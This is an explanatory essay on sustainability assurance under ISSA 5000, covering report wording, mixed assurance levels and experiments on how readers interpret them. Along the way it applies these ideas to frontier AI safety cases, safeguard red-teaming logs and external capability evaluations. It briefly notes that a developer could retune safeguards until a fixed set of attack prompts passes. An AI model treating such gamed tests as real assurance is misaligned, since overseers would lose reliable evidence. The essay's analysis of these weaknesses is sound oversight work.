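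An assurer should therefore ask for the full log of attempts as well as the final count, including any attempts that the developer stopped early. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. A developer could also adjust the safeguards after each failure until the same 300 prompts all passed, but those prompts would then no longer be a fair sample of what users might try.

The 95 per cent in this calculation accounts only for chance in the sample. The log could also be incomplete or the prompts too easy, so the figure does not measure the assurer's confidence in the claim as a whole.

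### Safety cases

A developer can set out its reasoning from tests to deployment in a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports a claim about a system's safety. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case about cyberattacks. The case's main claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support this. The first is that, even without safeguards, the system would not give attackers extra help with conventional attacks in any realistic setting. The second is that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

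This is an "inability" argument, because the developer argues that the system cannot cause the harm. If the system could cause it, the developer can instead argue that its controls prevent the harm (a "control" argument) or give reasons to trust that the system won't cause it (a "trustworthiness" argument).

An assurer could check that each piece of evidence exists, that it supports the claim attached to it, and that the claims together justify the main one. It could also check how the developer dealt with "defeaters", the specific doubts that could undermine the argument. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people from outside the company help look for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

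The assurer would still need criteria for judging whether a safety case is good enough. Engineering standards for car electronics and aircraft software define how much assurance work is appropriate for a given level of risk. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI and knew of no standardised guidelines for assessing confidence in its safety cases.

They also tried to calculate confidence with Assurance 2.0, an existing method for building and assessing safety cases. They took a small fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the fragment's overall claim, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component:

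0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

Adding the doubts gives almost the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7 per cent make 4.9 per cent. If confidence in each component were 95 per cent, multiplying would give about 70 per cent confidence in the whole fragment, and a full safety case has many more components.

The multiplication assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any of them does. Barrett and colleagues note that several different arguments for the same claim might improve the result. For example, if two independent arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 1 per cent. But if both rely on tests by the same team, one flawed test could make both fail.

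Someone also has to estimate the probabilities for the components. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts makes estimates over several rounds, and Barrett and colleagues propose a version that uses language models instead of experts. An assurer could rerun the process and read the reasoning, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and similar models may share blind spots. The researchers found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, although they thought that trying could improve a safety case.

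Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If 1 in 20 of the forecaster's predictions of sun turn out to be wrong, people can be 95 per cent confident in the next one. Claim D has no comparable record. A year without a catastrophe is 99 per cent likely if the annual risk is 1 per cent, and 99.99 per cent likely if the risk is 1 in 10,000, so one such year provides almost no evidence about which risk estimate is right.

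### Conditions and expiry dates

Later changes at the dairy do not affect a conclusion on its emissions for a past year, but a conclusion that a model "does not reach threshold T" can become outdated within days if the developer retrains the model or connects it to a new tool.

ISSA 5000 deals with only part of this problem. Paragraph 164 requires the assurer to respond to facts it learns after signing if they might have changed its report had it known them then. Suppose an assurer signs a conclusion on claim C in March. If someone discovers in June that the testers used the wrong answer key, the assurer must act. If the developer instead adds a tool in June, the March conclusion was correct when signed, but a customer who reads it in July could be misled.

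According to the standard's guidance, tests of last year's reported information usually provide little or no evidence for this year's. The assurer may be able to reuse them if the subject has not fundamentally changed and the assurer carries out procedures to confirm that they are still relevant. By the same reasoning, a developer should not apply a conclusion about one model version to the next just because both have the same product name.

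A conclusion on claim C should therefore state the conditions under which it holds, such as:

- the exact model version, with its tools, safeguards and usage limits
- the group of users who have access
- the date of the tests and the methods that testers used to bring out the model's abilities
- the changes that end the conclusion, for example further training or weaker safeguards
- an expiry date that applies even if the developer changes nothing.

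The expiry date is necessary because, even if the model stays the same, someone may publish a better way to get past its safeguards or release a tool that makes it more capable. Someone also has to monitor the stated conditions. The developer knows when it changes the model, so it would have to tell the assurer and stop citing the conclusion once a condition fails.

### Undeserved credit

Critics could argue that assurers should not assure forecasts. A reader who sees an assurance report next to the 2035 target may think an independent expert expects the group to meet it. The group could choose a target it will probably miss, obtain a clean conclusion and benefit from it for years before anyone can prove the target wrong. The disclaimer may not help much if readers skip it.

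But the dairy group can publish its target without assurance, and readers would then have no independent check that the starting figure is correct, that the board has approved money for the new heating, or that the group gave its bank the same growth forecast. An assurer that insisted on proper disclosure would also make the group explain how much the target depends on the grid. I think these benefits justify assurance on such a plan if the report separates the calculation from the assumptions.

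The objection is much stronger for claim D. Most of the uncertainty is in the assumptions, and there is no accepted method for estimating the risk and no record of past forecasts to compare an estimate with. An assurer could still check the narrower claim that the developer followed its published method. However, if the developer then advertised "independent assurance that the risk is low", it would be claiming something the assurer had not examined. The assurer should agree to the narrower engagement only if its conclusion will state plainly that it does not cover whether the risk is low.

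## Writing the conclusion, including reports that mix levels

The dairy group's assurer now has to tell readers what it checked and what it found. Paragraph 188 of the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) requires a written report with a clear conclusion. An assurer may add a symbol, such as a tick, only if the written report is readily available wherever the symbol appears, for example through a link.

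### The report part by part

The standard has no fixed template for the report, but paragraph 190 lists what it must contain at a minimum. The conclusion comes first, so readers who stop after half a page will still see it.

| Part of the report | What it tells readers |
| --- | --- |
| Title and addressee | That the assurer is independent, which level (or levels) the report gives, and whom it is for |
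| Conclusion | The company, the information covered, the period, the level, the criteria and the result |
| Basis for the conclusion | The assurance standard, the ethics and quality rules the assurer follows, and whether it has enough evidence |
| Other information | What else is in the same document, and that the conclusion does not cover it |
| Responsibilities for the information | That management prepared the information and runs the controls behind it |
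| Inherent limitations, if significant | Which figures are hard to measure or predict, and why |
| Assurer's responsibilities | How the assurer assesses and responds to risks, in general terms |
| Summary of work performed | What the assurer did (limited assurance only) |
| Signature, place and date | Who is answerable, and up to when the assurer considered events |

For a listed company, the report must also name the person who led the engagement, except in rare cases where this would put someone in danger. The report may mention an outside expert but must not name them unless the law requires it, because readers might think the expert shares responsibility for the conclusion.

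The assurer has to describe the scope exactly. In an example in the IAASB guide, the assurer lists three emissions figures with their values, then states that it gives no conclusion on anything else in the annual report. Two of the figures are for purchased electricity. One uses the local grid's average emissions, and the other takes account of the company's electricity contracts. A company that buys wind power can therefore publish two very different totals, and readers of an assurance report on "electricity emissions" would not know which one the assurer checked.

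Vague wording about the criteria can also mislead. The IAASB considers a company's claim of "substantial compliance" with a reporting framework inadequate, because readers cannot tell which requirements the company skipped. The same applies to an assurer that says it worked "based on" ISSA 5000.

The conclusion also depends on the type of criteria. Under compliance criteria, the assurer concludes on whether the company followed the rules. Fair presentation criteria may require disclosures beyond the specific rules if readers would otherwise be misled, so the assurer must also consider the report's overall structure and content. The assurer need not do this under compliance criteria, but if it finds the information misleading, it must raise the problem with management and decide whether to tell readers.

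The section on inherent limitations is most useful for figures that rely on other companies' data. The dairy group's 106,000 tonnes cover fuel, refrigerants and electricity at its own sites. Suppose the group also estimates that its suppliers, including farms, emit 1.5 million tonnes. Reporting frameworks class supply-chain emissions as Scope 3, direct emissions as Scope 1 and emissions from purchased electricity as Scope 2. The group cannot inspect every farm's records, so the assurer may warn that better data could produce a materially different figure. The assurer still needs evidence for the figure, as it does for forecasts.

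### Describing the work

For limited assurance, paragraph 190(i) requires the summary of work to describe the nature, timing and extent of the procedures well enough for readers to understand the assurance obtained.

The dairy's assurer could write that it "performed analytical procedures on emissions". This would be true whether it used separate emissions rates for milk powder and everything else, or used one rate for all products and so missed the 6,000-tonne error. A more informative summary would say that it predicted emissions from output using two rates, compared all 20 sites, and examined gas bills for the powder plant.

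The summary can also list what the assurer did not do. In one of the IAASB guide's examples, the assurer discloses that it did not test the data behind the company's estimates or make its own estimates. I find this more useful than a long list of completed procedures, since most readers do not know what a fuller engagement would have included.

The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (November 2025), eight model reports written by the board's staff, leaves this part almost blank because the staff worried that assurers would copy sample text that didn't fit their engagements. The concern is sensible, but as a result the part of a limited report that varies most has no complete model.

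A reasonable assurance report needs no such summary. According to the IAASB, an assurer that gives a clean reasonable assurance opinion always has enough evidence for it, and a list of procedures would not help readers understand this. The limited assurance report can therefore appear to describe more work than the reasonable assurance report, so the board suggests that assurers explain the difference.

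### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed

An assurer cannot give a clean conclusion if the information is materially misstated, or if the assurer lacks evidence on something that could be material. The assurer then has to decide whether the problem is also "pervasive", meaning that it is not confined to particular parts of the information, affects a substantial proportion of it, or concerns a disclosure fundamental to readers' understanding.

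| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The information is wrong | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| The assurer cannot get enough evidence | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion |

Suppose the dairy has lost the gas bills for its powder plant and the supplier will not provide copies. The assurer cannot confirm about 9,000 of the 106,000 tonnes. This is more than the materiality of 5,000 tonnes, but the rest of the sustainability report is sound. The assurer therefore gives a *qualified* conclusion, which is its usual conclusion "except for the possible effect" of the missing evidence. If it instead knew that the total was 6,000 tonnes too low and management refused to correct it, it would write "except for the effect" of the error.

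One of the IAASB staff's examples illustrates an adverse conclusion. The law requires a company to assess both how sustainability issues affect its business and how its business affects people and the environment. The company fails to complete this assessment and reports under other standards instead, so the assurer has to state that the report does not comply with the law.

*Disclaimer.* In another example, a company reports what share of its orders at one location came from deforestation-free products. The location brings in 80 per cent of the company's revenue, but management cannot support the figures. The assurer states that it does not express a conclusion. It also leaves out the summary of work because readers might take a list of procedures as a sign that the assurer had done enough.

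Several small errors can together be material even if they are measured in different units. The dairy might slightly understate its injuries, water use and waste. The assurer cannot add injuries to cubic metres, but according to the IAASB guide, it may still conclude that the report as a whole is materially misstated if every error makes the dairy look better.

In an adverse conclusion at the limited level, the assurer states that the information does not comply, instead of using the wording "nothing has come to our attention". By that point the assurer has investigated the problem and established a material misstatement. The model adverse report still includes the standard sentence that limited assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. A company's defenders could quote that sentence to play down the finding, although it describes the engagement in general and not the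 evidence for the misstatement.

Assurers can also add an "emphasis of matter" paragraph, which doesn't modify the conclusion but draws attention to a fundamental issue the company has already disclosed, such as uncertainty about the long-term effects of a chemical spill. The IAASB warns that these paragraphs lose their effect if assurers use them too often, and that they cannot replace a qualified conclusion.

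### Two levels in one report

Under ISSA 5000, a company can get reasonable assurance on some information and limited assurance on the rest through a combined engagement. The assurer can give both conclusions in one report or issue two separate reports.

The case for mixing levels is mainly practical. The dairy group has gas and electricity bills for its own sites and has fixed the gap it found in that data, but its figure for the farms rests on estimates from thousands of suppliers. If both had to be ready before either could receive reasonable assurance, investors could wait years for the stronger check on figures that already have good records. The group can instead obtain reasonable assurance on its direct emissions first and use what it learns about the requirements to improve its other data. Some laws raise the level in stages for the same reason. An AI developer could likewise obtain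 reasonable assurance on a test score and limited assurance on its compliance with a release procedure.

The assurer cannot keep the evidence for the two parts completely separate. Suppose its tests for the reasonable assurance opinion on emissions show that the dairy's software accepts returns with missing months. If the same software collects the injury data, the assurer has to consider whether the injury data could be incomplete too, even though it gets only limited assurance.

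### How the IAASB's model report separates them

Illustration E in the IAASB staff's collection is an assurance report for an invented listed company, with reasonable assurance on its climate disclosures and limited assurance on the rest of its sustainability report. The assurance report's title names both levels. The opinion on the climate disclosures comes first, and the limited assurance conclusion follows under its own heading.

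The two parts then share most sections, including those on independence and management's responsibilities. The assurer's responsibilities appear twice, once for each level, and the summary of work covers only the limited part. So a reader sees a detailed list of procedures for the weaker conclusion and none for the stronger one. The staff offer a sample explanation for this difference, which says that limited assurance varies and that readers need the detail as context.

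If one conclusion is not clean, the heading must show which one. For example, the dairy could receive a clean opinion on its emissions but, because of a problem with the injury data, a qualified conclusion on everything else.

Companies should consider two features of Illustration E before copying it. It gives limited assurance on everything except the disclosures labelled "Climate-related Disclosures", so a reader who cannot tell where that section begins and ends cannot tell which level applies to a given figure. It also divides the report by topic rather than by data quality. The climate section presumably includes supply-chain emissions and climate strategy, which would receive reasonable assurance even though the same report warns of significant uncertainty about both. A count of employees would receive only limited assurance, even if the company has excellent records.

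This is permissible, because the level of assurance describes the assurer's work and not the precision of the figure. But readers may well assume that a figure with reasonable assurance is more exact than one with limited assurance. For the dairy, dividing the report figure by figure would be clearer.

### How mixed reports can mislead

The simplest problem is a symbol that doesn't show the level of assurance. Suppose the dairy prints the same tick beside every assured figure and explains on page 94 that some ticks mean reasonable assurance and others limited. Few readers will turn to page 94, and an analyst who copies the numbers into a spreadsheet will probably lose the ticks.

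Ratios cause a less obvious problem. The dairy divides 106,000 tonnes of emissions by 520,000 tonnes of products and reports 0.204 tonnes of emissions per tonne of product. The emissions have reasonable assurance, but the assurer has done only limited work on the output figure. If the dairy had overstated its output by 10 per cent, at 572,000 tonnes, the ratio would be 0.185, and the dairy would look about 9 per cent more efficient than it was, although the emissions figure was correct.

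To give a reasonable assurance opinion on the ratio itself, an assurer would need enough evidence for both numbers. Without that evidence, the ratio should carry the lower of the two numbers' assurance levels, or none if either number has no assurance. The company may wrongly give the ratio the numerator's assurance level instead.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Last year the dairy reported 98,000 tonnes with limited assurance, so the corrected total is 8.2 per cent higher. If that figure had been 4,000 tonnes too low, the real rise would be only 3.9 per cent. When the conclusion does not cover last year's figures and they had a different level of assurance, paragraph 210 requires the assurer to say so in a separate paragraph, but a chart on the company's website may not include that warning.

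A well-checked figure can also make the figures around it look more reliable. The dairy could announce that its "operational emissions have reasonable assurance" next to a chart of its whole footprint of about 1.6 million tonnes, although operational emissions are only 106,000 tonnes, less than 7 per cent of the total. Experiments would be needed to show how readers react to such a chart, but the company has an incentive to put its strongest label where most people will see it.

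Figures outside the engagement get much less scrutiny than figures assured at either level. The assurer must read them and consider whether they conflict with the assured information or with what it learned during the engagement. If it finds a material misstatement that management will not correct, it must act, which may mean describing the error in its report or withdrawing from the engagement. It does not otherwise test these figures, and it gives no conclusion on them.

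### Labels that stay with the figure

The IAASB guide suggests several ways to mark assured information, including icons, separate headings and coloured sections. It also lets the assurer identify the figures in an appendix to its report. Each can work if the company and the assurer use the same labels. A table that shows the level beside the number is harder to misread, and the dairy's could look like this:

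| Disclosure | This year's figure | Assurance this year | Assurance last year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct emissions | 82,000 tonnes | Reasonable | Limited |
| Purchased electricity (grid average) | 24,000 tonnes | Reasonable | Limited |
| Farms and other suppliers | 1.5 million tonnes | Limited | None |
| Products made | 520,000 tonnes | Limited | None |
| Emissions per tonne of product, own sites | 0.204 tonnes | Limited | None |
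| Employee satisfaction | 78 out of 100 | None | None |

The words "reasonable", "limited" and "none" are clearer than ticks and daggers. The last row needs a label too, because a blank cell could mean that the figure has no assurance or that someone forgot the label. The assurance report should repeat the same names and values, so that a reader can match each conclusion to its figures without having to interpret a phrase such as "selected information". If the company publishes its data as a spreadsheet, that also needs a column for the assurance level.

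## What readers infer from each level

Even if the dairy group prints "limited" or "reasonable" beside every figure, the labels only help readers who know roughly how much work each level involves. In experiments, researchers have shown people a company's sustainability disclosure with an assurance report, varied the level of assurance, and asked how much they trust the disclosure. The results conflict. Some readers trust the disclosure more with reasonable assurance, some trust it equally with either level, and in one experiment readers trusted it more with limited assurance.

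### Investors compared with auditors

An expectation gap is a difference between what readers think assurance provides and what assurers think it provides. Researchers have known of such gaps in financial audits since the 1970s. In *Managing Expectations* (2025), Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues looked for one in sustainability assurance. They recruited 117 MBA students to stand in for private investors, and 110 auditors with an average of 8.7 years' experience. Most of the students had invested before, and most of the auditors had worked on sustainability engagements.

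Participants read about a fictional electronics manufacturer that was under pressure to use less fresh water and had beaten its reduction target for the year. Each participant then saw an assurance report at one level. The limited version followed US wording, which describes the work as "substantially less in scope" than for reasonable assurance and says that the auditor does not express an opinion. Participants rated, from 1 to 11, how confident they were that the water disclosure was fairly stated, how likely it was to be accurate, and how likely it was to be complete. The table shows the average of the three ratings.

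| Level | Auditors | MBA students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable | 7.52 | 7.38 |
| Limited | 5.80 | 6.49 |
| Difference | 1.72 | 0.89 |

The students were less confident with limited assurance than with reasonable assurance, but the drop was only about half as large as the auditors'. With limited assurance, the students were 0.69 points more confident than the auditors, a gap at least as large as chance would produce about 4 per cent of the time. With reasonable assurance, the two groups did not differ significantly.

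The gap is modest. At the limited level, answers within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so many students were less confident than the average auditor. The evidence that the gap is larger for limited than for reasonable assurance comes from a one-sided test (p = 0.042). This is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

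Bhaskar and colleagues treat the auditors' answers as a description of what auditors believe. The auditors could have been too cautious, so to tell whether the students were overconfident in absolute terms, we would have to know how often disclosures with limited assurance turn out to be wrong.

On separate questions at the limited level, the students rated the disclosure's accuracy about 0.9 points higher than the auditors did, but its completeness only 0.2 points higher. The students seem to have been fairly alert to the possibility that the company had left something out.

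The students also rated management as slightly more credible when the company had chosen reasonable assurance, although this result was only marginally significant. The auditors did not, perhaps because they know how common limited assurance is. According to figures cited in the paper, fewer than 10 per cent of the large US companies that published sustainability reports in 2023 had chosen reasonable assurance. Judging managers by the level of assurance would make sense only where companies can choose the level.

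### Readers who trusted limited assurance as much, or more

Less specialised readers gave a different result. Sheldon and Jenkins (2020), in *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance*, recruited people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All had bought shares in the past year, but none traded for a living. Of the 260 people who finished, the researchers excluded 107, mainly for failing comprehension questions, and analysed answers from the other 153.

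The readers saw greenhouse gas emissions figures for an invented drinks company, which were about 60 per cent better than the industry average for some readers and about 60 per cent worse for others. Each reader also received a limited assurance report, a reasonable assurance report or neither. They then rated how reliable and credible the company's disclosures were, and how confident they were that the report represented its true performance. The table gives the average rating on a scale from −3 to +3.

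| Emissions | No assurance | Limited | Reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better than average | 1.44 | 2.08 | 1.65 |
| Worse than average | 2.10 | 1.40 | 1.94 |
| All readers | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.80 |

Overall, readers found the company's report equally believable with limited assurance, reasonable assurance or no assurance. Without assurance, they believed bad news more readily than good news, presumably because they expect companies to boast. With either level of assurance, this difference was not significant.

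Assurance significantly increased belief only when the news was good and the assurance was limited. Reasonable assurance had no significant effect on belief in good news, so the company would have got more credibility from the cheaper check. Sheldon and Jenkins warn that companies might use limited assurance to manage impressions.

Answers to a supplementary question may explain part of this pattern. The researchers asked the 67 readers who had seen no assurance report to what extent someone had verified the emissions figures. Their materials did not mention verification, but 62 (92.5 per cent) thought there had been at least some, and 52 thought there had been at least a moderate amount. The question may have prompted some of these answers, since asking "to what extent" suggests that there had been some verification. But if most readers assume that someone checks published emissions figures,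 a reasonable assurance report adds little to what they already believe.

That would not explain why limited assurance did better. Under US rules, a limited report mentions that a higher level exists, but a reasonable report does not mention the lower one. The researchers think this comparison may have helped the limited report. This is odd, because learning that the company could have bought a stronger check gives readers a reason to trust the figures less. Only 18 people saw good news with reasonable assurance, so the difference between the levels could easily be due to chance.

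A larger experiment, however, found a similar reversal. In *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*, Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023) tested 436 private investors in the United States. They varied the level of assurance and whether the sustainability assurance report was separate from or combined with the assurance report on the company's finances. When the reports were separate, investors who saw limited assurance found the sustainability information more credible, and judged the investment more favourably, than those who saw reasonable assurance. The level made no difference when the reports were combined.

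Dilla and colleagues conclude that even slight changes in wording may lead investors to think that limited assurance is the higher level. This is a more serious problem than the gap among the MBA students, who ranked the levels correctly, because a reader who reverses the order would reward a company for buying less assurance.

In an earlier experiment, Hodge et al. (2009) found that assurance made environmental and social information seem more reliable, but neither the level of assurance nor the type of assurer had a significant effect on its own. Readers placed more confidence in a report with reasonable assurance from a top-tier accounting firm than in one with reasonable assurance from a specialist consultant, but the type of assurer made no difference when the assurance was limited.

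### Analysts who noticed the level but didn't act on it

In *The Impact of Combating Bribery and Corruption Report Assurance*, Quick and Yalçin (2025) gave financial analysts in Turkey an invented construction company's report on how it fights bribery. The report had limited assurance, reasonable assurance or none, and any assurance came from either the company's financial statement auditor or another audit firm.

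The analysts understood that reasonable assurance was the higher level. On a seven-point scale, they rated the level of assurance at 4.30 when it was limited and 5.15 when it was reasonable. Their trust in the bribery report also rose with the level of assurance, from 3.52 with none to 4.74 with limited and 5.34 with reasonable assurance.

The analysts made nearly the same decisions with limited assurance as with reasonable assurance. Their own willingness to buy the company's shares was 2.78 without assurance, 4.48 with limited assurance and 4.47 with reasonable assurance. The level also had no significant effect on whether they would recommend the shares or how they assessed the company's credit risk. Knowing that someone had checked the report seems to have been enough for an investment decision.

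The effect of the assurance level on trust also depended on who gave the assurance. When another audit firm gave it, trust was 4.30 at the limited level and 5.57 at the reasonable level. When the company's own auditor gave it, trust was 5.17 at the limited level and 5.13 at the reasonable level. The analysts considered the company's auditor more competent, and may have relied on its knowledge of the company instead of the stated level.

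These figures come from 116 of the 237 analysts who answered the main questions. Quick and Yalçin excluded the other 121 for failing attention checks, including 84 who could not correctly say whether the bribery report had received any assurance. With all 237 included, the overall effect of assurance level was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.466). Such exclusions are common in experiments, but the results may not apply to investors who read reports less attentively.

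The exclusions may be another sign of the problem found among the drinks company's readers. Of the 52 analysts given a bribery report without assurance, 29 failed the checks, presumably in most cases because they answered that the report had been assured. They had read that a large audit firm had given the company clean opinions on its financial statements for six years, and some may have assumed that those opinions covered the bribery report too.

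### Why the results conflict

In the experiments by Bhaskar and colleagues, Sheldon and Jenkins, Dilla and colleagues, and Quick and Yalçin, each participant saw only one level of assurance. This avoids hinting at the purpose of the experiment, but a person who reads "reasonable assurance" for the first time cannot tell that it is the highest level available, and in everyday English "reasonable" can mean merely adequate. Readers of a report that mixes levels can compare the two conclusions and might distinguish them better.

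The experiments also differed in how much they drew participants' attention to the level of assurance. Bhaskar and colleagues asked participants about the assurance report, corrected those who answered wrongly and made them try again. They then asked how confident participants felt "given the assurance report". In the experiment on the drinks company's emissions, the questions were about the company's disclosures and did not mention the assurance. Participants are more likely to use the assurance report when their attention is on it.

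Expertise probably matters too, since the auditors distinguished the levels most clearly. But it cannot explain why the MBA students and the 436 private investors, both non-professional groups, ranked the levels in opposite orders.

Some of the conflict may be due to chance. Among the MBA students, the difference between levels was about half a standard deviation. The drinks company experiment had 46 readers who saw limited assurance and 39 who saw reasonable assurance, and a study of that size would detect a difference that large only about six times in ten. Failing to find a difference in a sample this small is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

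Summaries of this literature need checking as well. Quick and Yalçin cite the drinks company experiment as evidence that only reasonable assurance makes a report more credible, but the experiment found an effect only for limited assurance. They also describe studies of real markets. In one, analysts made more accurate forecasts for companies with reasonable assurance, but this could also be because companies with good data are more likely to choose the higher level.

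The experiments with positive results are some evidence that readers respond to the level of assurance when something draws their attention to it. Even then, they may respond too little or base their decisions on other things. None of this research used an assurance report written under ISSA 5000, which requires limited assurance reports to describe the work in more detail, so readers could respond differently to the new wording.

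### Mistaken inferences

Critics of limited assurance often argue that it gives false comfort. The table separates the mistakes readers have made in experiments from those supported so far mainly by argument. The examples refer to the dairy group.

| What a reader may infer | Why it is wrong | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone has checked the emissions figure, although there is no assurance report. | The dairy may have published it without any outside check. | Shown by experiment |
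| Limited assurance is nearly as good as reasonable assurance, or better. | The assurer does less work and accepts a higher risk of missing an error. | Shown by experiment, but not in every group |
| The assurer checked the whole sustainability report. | The conclusion may cover three figures. | Argued, with indirect support |
| The assurer has certified that the dairy performs well. | A clean conclusion can cover very high emissions. | Argued, with ambiguous support |
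| "Nothing has come to our attention" means there are no errors. | The assurer may have missed some. | Argued; average ratings suggest most readers do not go this far |
| "Limited" means that the assurer checked fewer topics. | It describes how deeply the assurer looked. | Argued |
| The assurer expects the dairy to meet its 2035 target. | The assurer gives no conclusion on whether it will. | Argued |

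The best documented of these mistakes is the belief that somebody must have checked the report, which readers hold even when a company has bought no assurance. This makes it more plausible that readers also take assurance on a few figures to cover the whole report. If most people assume verification when nothing mentions it, an assurance report is unlikely to make them more suspicious of the pages it leaves out. To test this, an experiment would have to ask readers which figures the assurer had covered.

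The drinks company experiment gives weak evidence on whether readers take assurance as a sign of good performance. Readers whose company had emissions far above the industry average rated it as an investment at −1.41 without assurance, −0.27 with limited assurance and −0.57 with reasonable assurance. Both increases over no assurance were significant. The readers may have confused a check of the figures with approval of them. They could also have reasonably inferred that a company willing to pay for a check of its bad results is honest. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

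The evidence gives less support to the fear that readers take a clean limited-assurance conclusion as a guarantee. The MBA students gave the water disclosure 6.49 out of 11, which is far from certainty, although they deducted too little when judged against the auditors.

US wording can lead readers to confuse scope with depth. An accountant takes "substantially less in scope" to mean fewer procedures on the same information, but a newcomer could reasonably take it to mean fewer subjects, and would then trust the water figure fully because it was covered. Readers who made this mistake would lower their confidence in the report's coverage more than in the accuracy of a covered figure. The water experiment did not test this because it asked about only one disclosure.

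It did not test the last mistake in the table either. The water disclosure included a five-year target, but the researchers asked whether the disclosure was fairly stated, accurate and complete, not whether the company would meet the target. An experiment on forecasts would need to ask readers that second question with and without assurance, and with and without the disclaimer that ISSA 5000 suggests.

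### What better wording can do

The simplest remedy is to name both levels in every report. Sheldon and Jenkins describe an experiment by Low and Boo (2012) in which less informed readers understood the level better when both the limited and the reasonable report included a statement contrasting the two. When the reports followed the US format, in which only the limited report has this comparison, only better-informed readers could identify the level.

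A reasonable assurance report on the dairy's emissions could add: "This is the higher of two levels of assurance. At the lower level, we would have done less testing." This would be easy to add and would help readers who get no comparison from the present format.

The form of the conclusion also seems to help some readers tell the levels apart. In a 2003 experiment, which Sheldon and Jenkins also describe, Hasan and colleagues compared a high-assurance report with four versions of a report giving moderate assurance, the older name for the lower level. Shareholders noticed a difference between the high-assurance report and three of the four versions, including one with a negative conclusion. A standard-setter could therefore test which wording works before making it compulsory.

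Describing the assurer's procedures has a less clear effect. Quick and Yalçin report that, in research by Vera-Muñoz, Gaynor and Kinney (2020), readers were most confident when reasonable assurance came with a description of procedures written for that engagement. But a long, specific list could impress readers as much after light work as after thorough work, which would widen the expectation gap. A test of such descriptions should therefore check whether confidence falls when the description reveals weak work, for example when the dairy's assurer discloses that it used one emissions rate for both milk and milk powder.

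Changes to the assurance report can't help readers who assume that an unassured disclosure was verified, because there is no report for them to read. Sheldon and Jenkins raise the possibility of requiring companies to state when a disclosure has no assurance. The word "none" in the dairy's table would do this.

Professional bodies have also called for investor education, but a better understanding of the words may not be enough. In research on financial audits summarised by Bhaskar and colleagues, auditors and investors came to agree on what the wording of an audit report meant, but still disagreed about how much work the auditor should do to support it. Similarly, a reader could know that limited assurance is the lower level and still imagine far more testing than took place.

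Companies could also avoid the problem by buying reasonable assurance, since the gap between students and auditors disappeared at that level. The researchers say they did not examine whether this would be worth the cost. KPMG, which sells both levels of assurance, supported the research with a grant.

### "No evidence of dangerous capability"

AI developers sometimes report that an external evaluator tested a model and found no evidence of a dangerous capability. Such a statement has the same form as a limited assurance conclusion. None of the experiments above used AI claims, so what follows is inferred from how readers interpret sustainability reports.

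The meaning of the sentence depends heavily on the evaluator's work, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 models sent for testing have a dangerous capability. A thorough evaluator, with six weeks and full access, finds it in 80 per cent of the models that have it, while a hurried evaluator, with three days and only the public version, finds it in 20 per cent. Neither raises false alarms.

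| | Thorough evaluator | Hurried evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models it misses | 4 | 16 |
| Safe models | 80 | 80 |
| Models with "no evidence" | 84 | 96 |
| Share of these that are dangerous | 4.8% | 16.7% |

Both evaluators can truthfully write the same sentence. But the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent after the thorough test and only to about 17 per cent after the hurried one, so a reader learns very little from the hurried test.

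The MBA students were told the level of assurance, warned that the work was lighter than it could have been, and asked questions to make sure they had noticed. They still adjusted too little by the auditors' standard. A customer who reads "no evidence of dangerous capability" in a system card, without a stated level or a comparison with a fuller test, has less reason to adjust at all. An AI evaluation also need not meet the minimum that ISSA 5000 sets for limited assurance, so the work behind that statement could be too light for an assurer to sign even a limited assurance report.

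Readers believed the drinks company's flattering figures more when they came with limited assurance. A finding that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability is also good news for its developer, and it is the kind of claim readers would discount without assurance. A light external check could therefore make readers trust the finding more than the check justifies. The drinks company result comes from a group of only 25 readers, so it is too weak to predict how large this effect would be.

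Readers may also rely on an evaluator's name instead of information about its work. The Turkish analysts trusted the company's own auditor equally at both levels. Readers of a system card might similarly trust any statement from a well-known technical evaluator or a government institute, whether it had spent three days or six weeks on the model. They may also assume that it checked every result in the card. If an evaluator tested only whether the model helps with biological weapons, the developer should mark the cyberattack results as not externally checked.

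An evaluator who reports "no dangerous capability" may have tested for one kind of harm against one threshold and formed no view on the release. Readers can still take the finding to mean "safe to release", just as they can infer good environmental performance from accurate emissions figures.

Readers may also take "no evidence" of a capability as a finding that the capability is absent, particularly when a news headline shortens it to "model found safe". The sustainability experiments did not cover this problem.

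Researchers could test these possibilities fairly cheaply by adapting the water experiment. They could give policymakers, business customers and journalists the same system card, varying only the description of the external test: none, three days with the public version, or six weeks with full access. Some readers would also see a sentence comparing the test with a fuller one. All readers would then estimate the chance that the model has the capability and name the results they think the evaluator checked.

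Experienced evaluators would answer the same questions, as the auditors did. Their answers would be a less settled benchmark, because AI evaluators have no shared standard for how much confidence a given amount of testing deserves. If they disagreed widely, better wording alone could not close the gap, because there would be no common professional judgement to convey.

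## Setting the level by law: the EU, the United States and Australia

Few large companies in Britain or the United States have bought reasonable assurance when it was optional, so lawmakers who want it usually have to require it.

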